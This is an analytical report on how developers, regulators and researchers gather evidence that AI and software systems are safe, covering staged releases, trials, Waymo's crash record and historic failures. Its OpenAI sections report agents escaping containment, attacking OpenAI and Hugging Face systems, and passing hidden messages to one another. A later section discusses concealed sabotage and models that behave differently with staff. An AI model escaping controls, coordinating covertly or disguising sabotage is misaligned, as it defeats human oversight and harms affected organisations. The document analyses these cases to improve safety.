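OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before a model moves to the next stage, a safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). An internal advisory group may examine the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees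 them.

The main protection changes from stage to stage. During research, OpenAI does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm, so it relies on containment and monitoring. Training runs without an internet connection, behind three layers of isolation, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out. Once staff use the model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code, which OpenAI calls a large change in risk. Before allowing this access, the company tests whether the model evades security restrictions and replays records of past coding work to see how it behaves.

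A clean record in containment is only weak evidence that a model is ready for staff use, because a model with no internet connection has had no chance to misuse one. The record from staff use supports public release better in one respect. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI gives staff the model with the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that the public will get, so the record concerns nearly the same system. Before public release, the company also reviews the alerts that its monitors raised during staff use. For its most capable models, it adds tests by outsiders.

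OpenAI learns about its own controls in the early stages. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training found a fault in the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the run continued for two and a half hours. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, not counting the time people take to decide.

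### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic used the partner stage for a different purpose in April 2026, when it judged its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a public release. It gave about 50 organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) explains the aim as giving the software industry time to prepare. *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) calls the restricted release a departure from how companies had previously released such models.

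Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) reported that the project's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. The company then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It said it wanted to offer the same abilities to everyone, but that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the very robust safeguards this would require.

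One week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that pass queries on some risky topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The Glasswing partners were upgraded to Mythos 5, the version with looser safeguards. The launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), partly explains the quick change. Anthropic had set the safeguards cautiously so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly", and accepted that they would sometimes block harmless requests. The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Strong but imprecise safeguards are easier to build than the strong and precise ones the company had described as a major challenge.

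The nine weeks between the two launches gave defenders time to repair flaws before others had tools of similar strength. That period provided little evidence that Fable 5 was safe for the public, because the partners had been using an earlier model and were defenders with no reason to attack anyone. Their clean record was not evidence that Fable 5's safeguards would stop a criminal who spent weeks trying to get round them. That evidence had to come from red teaming before Fable 5's launch and monitoring after it.

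### Trials in medicine

Hospitals can test an AI system on real patients without exposing them to its mistakes by running a silent trial, in which the system analyses patients' data as it arrives but doctors do not see the results. Researchers later compare the system's answers with the diagnoses. This tests the system on the hospital's own machines and mix of patients, which may differ a great deal from those behind the developer's data. The email agent's developer could similarly record what the agent would have done with each message and compare that with what the user did.

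A silent trial cannot show how people respond to the system. A doctor may ignore a correct warning or accept a wrong one, and an email user may stop checking. Researchers study these effects in a randomised trial, where they choose at random which patients get the new method. After that, hospitals keep monitoring the system in routine use, because equipment and patients change.

The largest such trial of AI in breast cancer screening included about 106,000 women in Sweden. For half of them, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual there. For the other half, an AI system first scored the images for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the images, and two read those with the highest scores. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that screening detected 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, and that false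 alarms were no more common with AI. Interim results had shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

Calculating these percentages required time as well as patients. The researchers had to count the cancers that screening had missed, which came to light only when doctors diagnosed them before the next screening:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
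| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The difference of 76 in the first row is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference of 11 in the second row is smaller than its standard error of about 13, so it could easily be due to chance. A fall in the second row would be clearer evidence of benefit, because the extra cancers found at screening may include some that would never have caused harm. The trial does give good evidence that the AI method missed no more cancers than two radiologists did, with much less work.

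Randomisation makes the two groups alike except for chance differences, even in ways nobody thought to measure. If the clinics had introduced the AI system and compared one year with the next, better X-ray machines or older patients could have explained the higher detection rate. The trial also tested radiologists using the AI system. A high score for the system alone would not have shown that radiologists find more cancers with it.

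Even a trial of this size provides little evidence about very rare failures. If some kind of serious error never occurred among the 53,000 women in the AI group, the 3/n rule would put its rate below about 1 in 18,000. A national programme that screens a million women a year could still have more than 50 such errors annually.

### Objections to staged release

Releasing a system to fewer people makes a catastrophe less likely, but not less severe if it happens. As Bishop and colleagues note, the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket, and no smaller first flight was possible. Similarly, a single user with a model's help might be able to start an epidemic. Staged release works best for harms that grow with use, such as misdirected email. For other harms, developers have to establish before the first stage that the system cannot cause them, or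 restrict the dangerous ability to people they have vetted. Separating Fable from Mythos is an attempt to restrict access in this way, and it helps only as far as the safeguards hold and the vetting is sound.

A developer who publishes a model's parameters cannot take them back, and anyone with a copy can keep using it and train away its safeguards. A developer can, however, withdraw access to a model it hosts. Anthropic cut off its customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the US government ordered a suspension under export control rules, and later restored it. A company that intends to publish a model can host it first and widen access in steps before publishing it. Publication is still a very large step, because it removes the monitoring as well as the limits on use. Even with a hosted model, the developer can only stop future failures, and cannot undo what an agent has already done,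 such as sending an email.

Early users also differ from later ones. Staff know the system's weaknesses, and volunteers tend to be enthusiasts. For ordinary failures, the developer can address this by choosing early users at random from everyone who will eventually have access, a method borrowed from medicine. If a service handles 100 million tasks a day, a random 1% of its users will produce about a million. At that rate, the 30,000 failure-free tasks needed to support the claim about the email agent would take about 45 minutes, though the trial should run for at least a few weeks to include weekends and month-end accounts.

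Even if early users are chosen at random, criminals can wait for general access before they reveal a method of attack, so a trial without incidents is poor evidence that the system will withstand their attacks. A model that can tell the developer's staff from the public might also behave differently with each, for the same reasons that make evaluation awareness a problem in tests.

Release stages that begin with the first customer do not cover harm that occurs during internal testing. In July 2026, OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity tests on its models, with reduced safeguards so that testers could see the models' full abilities. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says nobody had instructed them to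 target Hugging Face. According to 日本時事新聞, the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. The agents had used an internal service for storing software packages to leave messages for one another, and they reached the internet through it.

OpenAI responded by setting separate conditions for training. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for models it meant to release. The company also held back its largest planned run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. Its *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development for any model with "Critical" abilities, regardless of release plans. In September the company placed Astra in that category for cybersecurity, the first model to reach it (*Path to Astra*). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for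 frontier AI training* goes further and says developers should have to document the evidence of safety before continuing any frontier run of this kind. Among such precautions, monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing it covers.

Cost and competition give companies a reason to shorten the stages. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to assess its latest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that Anthropic went from considering all existing safeguards insufficient to releasing a model publicly in less than three months.

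Running many copies at once can make up for some of the lost time, but it does not help with problems that take time to appear, such as cancers that emerge between screenings or a method of attack that takes someone two months to invent. Inside a company, much depends on whether anyone can insist on waiting. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that the chair of OpenAI's safety committee testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed. AI developers could also copy a protection from medical research, where researchers register a trial's length and measures of success before the first patient enrols, so that anyone can see if the sponsor later cuts the trial short.

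## Records of systems in use, and what carries over to a new version

A system in general use builds up experience faster than any trial could. Driverless cars have the fullest record of any learned system, because US operators must report crashes to NHTSA and one of them, Waymo, also publishes its mileage. Such a record is good evidence about the cars that produced it. Developers usually want to rely on it for the next version or the next city as well, but it is much weaker evidence for those.

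### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts in the first three rows are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes.

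| Kind of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury, involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Injury, involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The percentage reduction in injury crashes is largest for single-vehicle crashes, where Waymo's cars had 2 and human drivers would have had 72. It is almost as large at intersections, with 15 against 404, and smallest for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 against 169. Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault, and even a carefully driven car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

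Three serious crashes are few enough for chance to matter. A count of 3 is compatible with a long-run average from 0.6 to 8.8, so the 95% interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%, if the human figure is exact. The count is also slightly uncertain because Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" when it cannot get the report in time. One more serious crash would raise the rate by a third, but the rate would still be far below the human rate.

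### How the human figure is chosen

Waymo takes its human crash rates from police reports in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. NHTSA estimates that drivers fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury crash rate by about half. It makes no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags. It also gives more weight to human crash rates in the districts where its cars drive most, since crashes are more common in dense parts of a city.

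Comparing crash rates measured in different units can double the result. In Waymo's example, two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash per 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A driverless car that crashes after 100 miles has done equally well, but would look twice as dangerous if compared with the figure of one crash per 200 miles. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles per mile for both human drivers and driverless cars.

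The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, checked the comparison by another method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 977 incidents involving several companies' automated cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Waymo had 64 crashes that met or might have met this standard in about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. Its rate was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%). Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, close to Waymo's own figure.

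The two studies reach this agreement despite using very different crash rates for human drivers. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27 for the wider urban area. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the gap, and most of the rest probably comes from the weight Waymo gives to the densest districts. Waymo also counts more minor injuries among its own crashes, which partly offsets the higher benchmark.

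Results for single cities are less certain. Teoh and colleagues found 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests this gap may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as reportable. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human one, but this figure is based on two crashes. Both studies also depend on mileage data that Waymo supplied. No national rule requires companies to publish their mileage, and the other operators release little or none, so nobody can make the same comparison for them.

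### Deaths

Waymo does not yet compare deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough to expect a statistically significant result, but it is close. At the human rate derived from the IIHS study, about 2.2 involvements in fatal crashes per 100 million miles, average drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. Waymo's count would have to be zero or one to be clearly lower at the 95% level. Waymo's distance is also close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed if no deaths occurred.

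Waymo cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. When its software took the place of the driver who started the crash, it avoided every one. When it took the place of the other driver, it avoided 82%. These results are encouraging, but they rely on the simulator's predictions of what everyone else would have done.

### Criticisms and Waymo's replies

The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so Teoh and colleagues warn that a lower crash rate than humans does not make a car "safe". Waymo answers that its comparison measures the effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. Waymo's newer vehicles explain little of the difference. In a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars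 in general and 90% fewer than the newest human-driven cars.

Driverless cars also travel empty between rides, which leaves fewer people to injure. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 crashed cars had nobody inside. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes that deploy airbags have fallen about as much as injury crashes. Empty seats cannot explain a fall in airbag deployments.

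Other limits are harder to remove. The human mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The comparison includes no freeways and little or no snow, and Quartz (2026) cites analysts who caution that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. A crash count also reflects the whole car, not just its learned parts. Understanding AI looked at the 45 most serious crashes in a period up to mid-2025 and found that the one most clearly Waymo's fault happened when a front wheel came off.

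### Miles with a driver watching

Tesla cites much larger totals, in the billions of miles, for its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system. A human driver has to watch the road and take over when the system makes a mistake, so those miles reflect the performance of the car and the driver together. Drivers also choose when to switch the system on and may favour easy roads.

Two very different systems can produce the same supervised record:

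| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous mistakes by the car | One per 10,000 miles | One per 500,000 miles |
| Share the driver corrects | 99% | 50% |
| Crashes with a driver watching | One per million miles | One per million miles |
| Crashes with no driver | One per 10,000 miles | One per 500,000 miles |

Without a driver, A crashes 50 times as often as B, but an analyst couldn't have learned this from the supervised crash record. Supervised miles are still very useful for finding mistakes to correct. To estimate how often a car would crash without a driver, an analyst also has to know how often the driver prevented a crash.

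Take-overs seem to supply that information, and California has required companies testing with safety drivers to report them. They have become less frequent as companies have driven further. Zhao and colleagues fitted standard models of software improvement to 51 months of Waymo's take-over data and found that the models forecast later take-overs well, but they argue against using the trend to decide whether a car is safe.

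One reason is that drivers take over when they don't need to, such as when the ride is uncomfortable, and fail to take over in dangerous moments that happen to end well. Their behaviour also changes as the car improves. For example, a car might get into 10 dangerous situations in 100,000 miles, of which the driver handles 9. A better version gets into only 5 over the same distance, but the driver has come to trust it and handles 3. Take-overs for danger have fallen by two thirds, while the number of unhandled dangerous situations has doubled from 1 to 2. A company that rewards a low take-over rate may encourage this pattern.

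The other reason is that a downward trend over many versions does not mean that each version was better than the last, and the decision is always about the latest one. If the latest update made the car much worse, a forecast based on earlier versions would stay the same until new failures arrived. Zhao and colleagues think such forecasts can legitimately be used to plan tests, and possibly as a source of prior beliefs, once someone has removed the unnecessary take-overs from the data and added the missed ones.

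### What a billion conversations can show

Developers of language models have begun to cite use in a similar way. Risk reports from 2025 and 2026 treat months of use by staff and the public as evidence that a model is unlikely to cause serious harm through its own misbehaviour. The volume of use is enormous, but the records differ from Waymo's because a wrong answer usually leaves no trace, and often the user never learns that it was wrong, whereas a crash leaves damage and the operator must report it.

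The smaller the share of failures that are reported, the less an absence of complaints shows about a system's safety. If a harm occurs in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, a billion conversations produce 100,000 cases. Even if only one affected user in 1,000 complains, the developer receives about 100 complaints and can investigate. A harm that occurs once in 100 million conversations produces 10 cases, and at the same reporting rate there is a 99% chance that none is reported. If every affected user complained, a billion conversations without a complaint would bound the failure rate at 3 in a billion by the 3/n rule. With one complaint per 1,000 cases, the bound is 3 in a million.

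The record is also weaker evidence when failures take a long time to discover. Suppose a model writes code with a security hole that typically takes six months to come to light. If use of the model doubles every three months, three quarters of all its conversations are less than six months old, so such holes would usually not have been found yet in most of the record. Waymo's mileage is recent too, but this matters less because a crash is known the same day.

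For concealed harms the reporting rate may be close to zero, and then no amount of use gives an upper bound on how often they occur. A criminal who gets useful help from a model does not report it. If a model disguised sabotage as an ordinary bug, the record would look normal. Months of wide use are therefore reasonable evidence against frequent, clumsy misbehaviour, but weak evidence against the rare, careful misbehaviour that the risk reports are mostly concerned with.

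Automated monitoring relies less on complaints, because a grader can read a random sample of conversations whether or not anyone objected. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1 in this way. The method works for failures that are visible in the text, but it cannot establish whether a user followed bad medical advice or whether a contract forwarded by an email agent reached someone who should not have had it.

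### Logs that leave out the kind of failure

Even a complete list of failures can mislead if it omits their types. Salako and Muhammad study this problem for the safety monitor in a driverless car, which can fail by braking for no reason or by missing a real danger. They compare an assessor whose log records the type of each failure with one whose log records only that a failure occurred. Both assessors use conservative Bayesian inference, so both believe they are being cautious.

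The two assessors need the same number of clean decisions as long as nothing fails, but different numbers after the first failure. Suppose an assessor is considering two explanations. A good monitor fails once in 100,000 decisions, almost always with a false alarm, and misses a danger only once in a billion. A bad monitor fails once in 10,000, with false alarms and missed dangers equally common. An entry of "failure" makes the bad explanation 10 times more probable relative to the good one, while an entry of "missed danger" makes it 50,000 times more probable, because a good monitor would hardly ever miss a danger.

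Each clean decision after the failure shifts the balance back by the same small amount in both cases. The assessor with the vague log regains her earlier confidence after about 25,600 clean decisions, and the assessor with the detailed log does so after about 120,000. If the failure was a missed danger, the first assessor has been much too optimistic, because her method gave her the most pessimistic conclusion for the vague entry, which is milder than the one for a missed danger.

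The gap can be far larger. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, a monitor fails once after about 900 billion decisions without a failure. An assessor who knows the type of failure needs around 10 trillion more to regain 95% confidence, roughly 1,000 times as many as an assessor who does not. If the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor never fails in that way, a single such failure permanently reduces her worst-case confidence to zero. These cases are deliberately extreme, and an assessor with more detailed prior beliefs would usually find a smaller gap. They still show that a cautious method cannot make up for a log that omits the type of failure.

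Salako and Muhammad also offer a way to use old logs when the failure types can no longer be recovered. The assessor calculates her confidence for every possible combination of types and uses the lowest result. With two failures of unknown type, she tries two false alarms, two missed dangers, and one of each. For the email agent, keeping better records from the start is simpler. "Two wrong actions in 50,000 tasks" could mean two newsletters in the wrong folder or two contracts sent to a competitor.

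### Proven in use

Some standards let engineers reuse a component on the basis of a proven-in-use argument, which treats the component as safe because it has operated for long enough without a dangerous failure. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the operating times suggested in an annex to IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics. For software in continuous use, 95% confidence takes 3 million failure-free hours at the lowest of four safety levels and 3 billion at the highest.

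The conditions are also demanding. The software must not change during the period, and the claim covers only that version on the same hardware. The operational profile must be identical. Someone must have an effective way to notice and record faults. After a failure, the count starts again because fixing the fault produces a different program.

Daniels and Tudor object to the method more generally, since it assumes the same chance of success on every run. They describe a program that adds 1 to a counter each time it runs. The counter can hold numbers up to 65,535, so the program succeeds 65,535 times in a row and is certain to fail on the next run, when the counter returns to zero. They also point out that running a million copies for an hour each is no substitute for running one copy for years. This matters for agents with memory, because a million short sessions with an email agent are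 weak evidence of what it will do after six months of accumulating notes about one user.

Service history still has some value, though these examples are a good reason to look for hidden state before counting hours. Daniels and Tudor themselves defend the aviation software standard DO-178 partly by its record. In nearly 30 years, no airliner was destroyed in passenger service because software developed to that standard failed to implement its requirements. This record covers a way of developing software used for many products, so it can carry over to a new version in a way that a single product's record cannot.

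Language-model services would fail most of the conditions. Developers replace the models every few months, change the background instructions in between, and add tools that lead people to new uses. Under a strict reading of a proven-in-use rule, they would have to discard the record after each change. In practice, assessors tend either to discard the whole record, which is wasteful, or to keep all of it, which is risky. Several researchers have tried to work out how much of an old record an assessor can justifiably keep.

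### From winter to summer

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers one of the easiest cases. A driverless car has operated in one city through autumn and winter without a failure, and the same car with the same software will operate there in spring and summer. Difficult situations, such as rain or darkness in heavy traffic, make up 14% of the winter driving and 9% of the summer driving. On this basis, the assessor is 90% confident that the car will fail no more often in summer than in winter.

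She also starts with 80% confidence, for each season, that the car fails in at most 1 of 10,000 scenarios, where a scenario is a short stretch of driving. She has to support a weaker claim, that it fails in at most 1 of 1,000 summer scenarios. With 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter record, her worst-case confidence in that claim is about 84%. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to about 90%. Roughly 120 more clean summer scenarios would have had the same effect, so each one is worth about eight winter scenarios.

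The exchange rate is poor because the winter record cannot rule out that the car is good in winter and bad in summer. Perhaps low summer sun dazzles its cameras, or more children play in the street. A long clean winter does make it improbable that the car is bad in both seasons, since it would probably have failed during the winter. But the assessor has left a 10% chance that summer is worse, and no amount of winter driving reduces it. The first few hundred winter scenarios therefore help most, and eventually more of them add almost nothing.

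The figure of 120 depends on this example's assumptions. The 90% is also a judgement, supported by the fall from 14% to 9% but not calculated from it. An assessor going in the opposite direction, from summer to winter, would have no grounds for such a belief.

In July 2026, Waymo said that it would soon begin driving without a human specialist in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver. Its 271 million miles are fairly good evidence about dry streets in San Diego. But Denver has snowy winters, and the cities in the record have almost no snow, so "no worse than before" would be a very doubtful starting assumption there. Waymo also reviews each configuration before release, and uses the crash record as a later check on whether that review works.

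### A new version of the system

The same problem arises when the conditions stay the same and the system changes. Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases, arguing that splitting them would make the results less precise and that researchers do the same for features such as automatic emergency braking. This is reasonable for measuring what the whole programme has achieved, but it gives less information about the release now on the road.

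The size of the fleet makes an increase in common crashes easier to detect. Waymo (2026) reported 220 million miles up to the end of March, about 50 million of them in the last quarter. At the average rate, the cars would have about 34 injury crashes over that distance. A release with twice that rate would have about 67, and the company would certainly notice. Serious crashes are much rarer, at about half a crash per quarter on average. A release that doubled their rate would cause about one, and nobody could detect that difference within a quarter. A release that had serious crashes as often as human drivers would cause about 11, which would stand out.

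Zhao and colleagues give a formula for how much evidence a new version needs from its own tests. The assessor states how confident she was in the old version before its tests, and how confident she is that the new version is no worse. The worst case then covers three possibilities: both versions are good, both are bad, or only the new one is bad. Tests of the old version without failures are evidence against both being bad, but only tests of the new version can provide evidence against it alone being bad.

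The assessor can apply the formula to the email agent. Before any tests, she was 90% confident that the old agent failed in at most 1 in 100,000 tasks. It then completed 20,000 tasks without a failure. She wants 95% confidence that the new agent fails in at most 1 in 10,000.

| Confidence that the new agent is no worse | Clean tasks the new agent needs |
|---|---|
| 99% | None |
| 95% | 6,100 |
| 90% | 13,200 |
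| 80% | 21,700 |
| 50% | 37,700 |

If the assessor is 99% confident that the new agent is no worse than the old one, the old record is enough by itself. At 90%, the new agent needs more clean tasks than the 8,300 that the old one needed with its favourable prior. At 50%, it needs more than the 30,000 required by the 3/n rule, which uses no earlier evidence. Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for cars. After 69 million miles without a death, a new version needs 19 million more if the assessor is 99% confident that it is no worse, and 170 million more if the assessor is 80% confident.

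Zhao and colleagues say that discarding knowledge from the old version's record may be unwise, even when the record makes the assessor's task harder, but that comparing the results with and without it is informative. The assessor also had a strong belief about the old version's design, whereas for the new version she has only a belief that it resembles the old one. When that belief is weak, better evidence about the new design would help more than a longer record of the old one.

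### When "no worse" is in doubt

For learned systems, the key number in the table is the hardest to justify. Weather records can show that roads are wet less often in summer, but no comparable measurement shows that a retrained model has not become worse at something rare. In OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.4, violent wrongdoing was rarer than with the previous model, but hateful replies and replies that encouraged emotional reliance were more than twice as common. Assuming that the new model was no worse would have been wrong for two of these three kinds of failure.

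Developers release a new model because it does better on most tasks, but it can still do worse on some, and a good average makes this harder to see. Greater ability can also create failures that the old model was too weak to produce. For example, an email agent that cannot follow a long thread will not act on an instruction buried at the bottom of one, but a more capable version might wrongly do so.

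Adding a tool changes the possible failures more directly. If the developer connects an email agent to the user's calendar, the agent's existing record contains no information about cancelled meetings, because it could not cancel them before. The old evidence may not hold for email either, since the agent can now send apologies for meetings it has moved. The developer can keep the old record for tasks in which the agent never uses the calendar, if she checks that calendar access does not change how the agent does them, but she has to build a new record for all other tasks.

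A new prompt leaves the model's parameters unchanged, but even a prompt's format can strongly affect the model's answers, so an assessor cannot assume that rewritten background instructions are harmless. The developer can easily compare the two versions by running the old and new instructions on the same 10,000 recorded requests and examining every case where the agent acts differently. If it acts differently in only 50 cases and people judge all 50 to be improvements, the assessor has a much better reason for confidence than the edit being small.

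The same comparison works for a new model, though the outputs will differ far more often, so someone must judge many more cases. A comparison on 10,000 requests provides almost no evidence about a failure that occurs once in a million. The old record can support a claim about such rare failures only if the new model is no worse on those too.

### Rules that rely on a similar earlier model

Regulators often accept a comparison with an existing system in place of a full assessment. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues mention the US rule that allows a medical device onto the market if it is substantially equivalent to one already there, and the European transport principle that a new system must be "globally at least equivalent" to an existing one. They observe that such rules do not specify how much weight to give the judgement of equivalence when new evidence comes in. The European Union's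 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI also lets a developer do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed.

There is a good case for rules of this kind, because without them a developer who corrects a small fault would have to repeat months of evaluation, and might leave the fault in place instead. They also let evaluators concentrate on models that are really new. Their weakness is that a developer can easily show that two models are similar in benchmark scores, training method or size, but what matters is whether their rare failures are similar, which is very hard to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% rise in a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a developer would need about 16 million test tasks for each model.

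When each new model is compared only with the one before it, differences too small to detect may add up. After ten updates that each raise the failure rate by 10%, the model fails 2.6 times as often as the original, even though every comparison found the two models similar. Confidence also falls with each update. An assessor who is 90% sure of each of the ten comparisons, and whose doubts about them are independent, can be only 35% sure that all ten were sound. A rule can limit this drift by requiring developers to compare every new model with the last one that had a full assessment, and to carry out another full assessment after a set date or number of versions.

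## Failures that followed good test results

Some systems have failed badly after passing their tests, and investigations often show which assumption behind the tests was wrong. In the six cases below, conditions had changed since the tests, nobody had tested for the harm that later occurred, people had given good scores more weight than a warning, or the test itself affected the outside world. Several cases had more than one of these causes.

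### Reused software in new conditions

The European rocket Ariane 5 used Ariane 4's guidance unit and its software almost unchanged. On Ariane 5's first flight, on 4 June 1996, the unit failed in a way it never had on Ariane 4. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) describes how the backup unit shut down about 30 seconds after lift-off and the active unit followed within a tenth of a second. This made the rocket swerve, break up and explode.

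The software had tried to store a number related to horizontal speed in a format with a maximum value of 32,767. Ariane 5 gains horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number became too large, and the software responded to the error by shutting down the unit. The backup ran the same software, so it could not take over. Programmers had identified seven variables that might cause such an error and protected four of them. They left this one unprotected because they reasoned, correctly for Ariane 4, that its value could not get that high.

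Engineers had tested the guidance unit rigorously, under harsher environmental conditions than they expected on Ariane 5. But they never tested it with the new rocket's flight path, because the project partners had agreed to leave that path out of the unit's specification. They also simulated many complete flights along that path, but with a computer model in place of the guidance unit. They had planned to include the real unit but decided against it in 1992, partly because they considered the unit already fully qualified. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software with the real flight path and reproduced the failure.

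A reused component can also contain faults that its original system prevented from causing harm. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited reused software from earlier models in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. Hospitals installed eleven Therac-25s, and six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987 (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*).

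The earlier Therac-20 had separate circuits that prevented the beam from turning on with the wrong settings. AECL left some of these circuits out of the Therac-25 and relied more on software. After the accidents, a physicist at the University of Chicago found the same software fault in his Therac-20, where it only blew fuses. The fuses blew as often as three times a week when new students were learning to use the machine, then stopped blowing for months. The Therac-20's safety record therefore depended on its circuits as well as its software.

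AECL's quality manager told users that the Therac-25's software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even if nothing failed in that time, the 3/n rule shows only that the failure rate was probably below about one in 900 hours. In its safety analysis, the company nevertheless put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, and gave no justification for the figure. It left programming errors out of the analysis on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them.

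In Tyler, Texas, a Therac-25 treated more than 500 patients in the two years before its first serious accident there. In March 1986 the operator typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons and quickly corrected it. The machine then set some of its parts for X-rays and others for electrons. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180. The patient died five months later, and a second patient died after the same malfunction in April.

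The fault appeared only when the operator edited the settings quickly. AECL's engineers ran the machine for a day after the first accident and could not reproduce the error. After the second, as Leveson and Turner describe, the hospital's physicist worked with the operator until he could type fast enough to trigger it. The operator had become faster with experience, which changed the operational profile and made the fault more likely to appear, even though the machine and its treatments were the same. Two years of use at slower typing speeds were therefore weak evidence of how the machine would behave when she typed faster.

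Proven-in-use rules require an identical operational profile, so they would have excluded the old record in both cases. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a property of the whole system in which software runs, not of the software itself.

### The sepsis predictor

What counts as a correct answer can also change. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems, released a model in 2018 that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

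Epic measured its sepsis model by the chance that it would score a patient with sepsis higher than one without, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The company reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 stays in their own hospital, 7% of which involved sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports 0.63. The model raised alerts for 18% of hospitalised patients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis. Of the sepsis patients it did flag, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time.

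The two results were based on different definitions of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and dated the onset from when a doctor responded, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria and removed scores from patients whose doctors had already acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but its definition was not clinically meaningful. The failed assumption was that predicting a bill and a doctor's response would be as useful as predicting the disease. About 12% of alerts were correct, so doctors would have needed to examine eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

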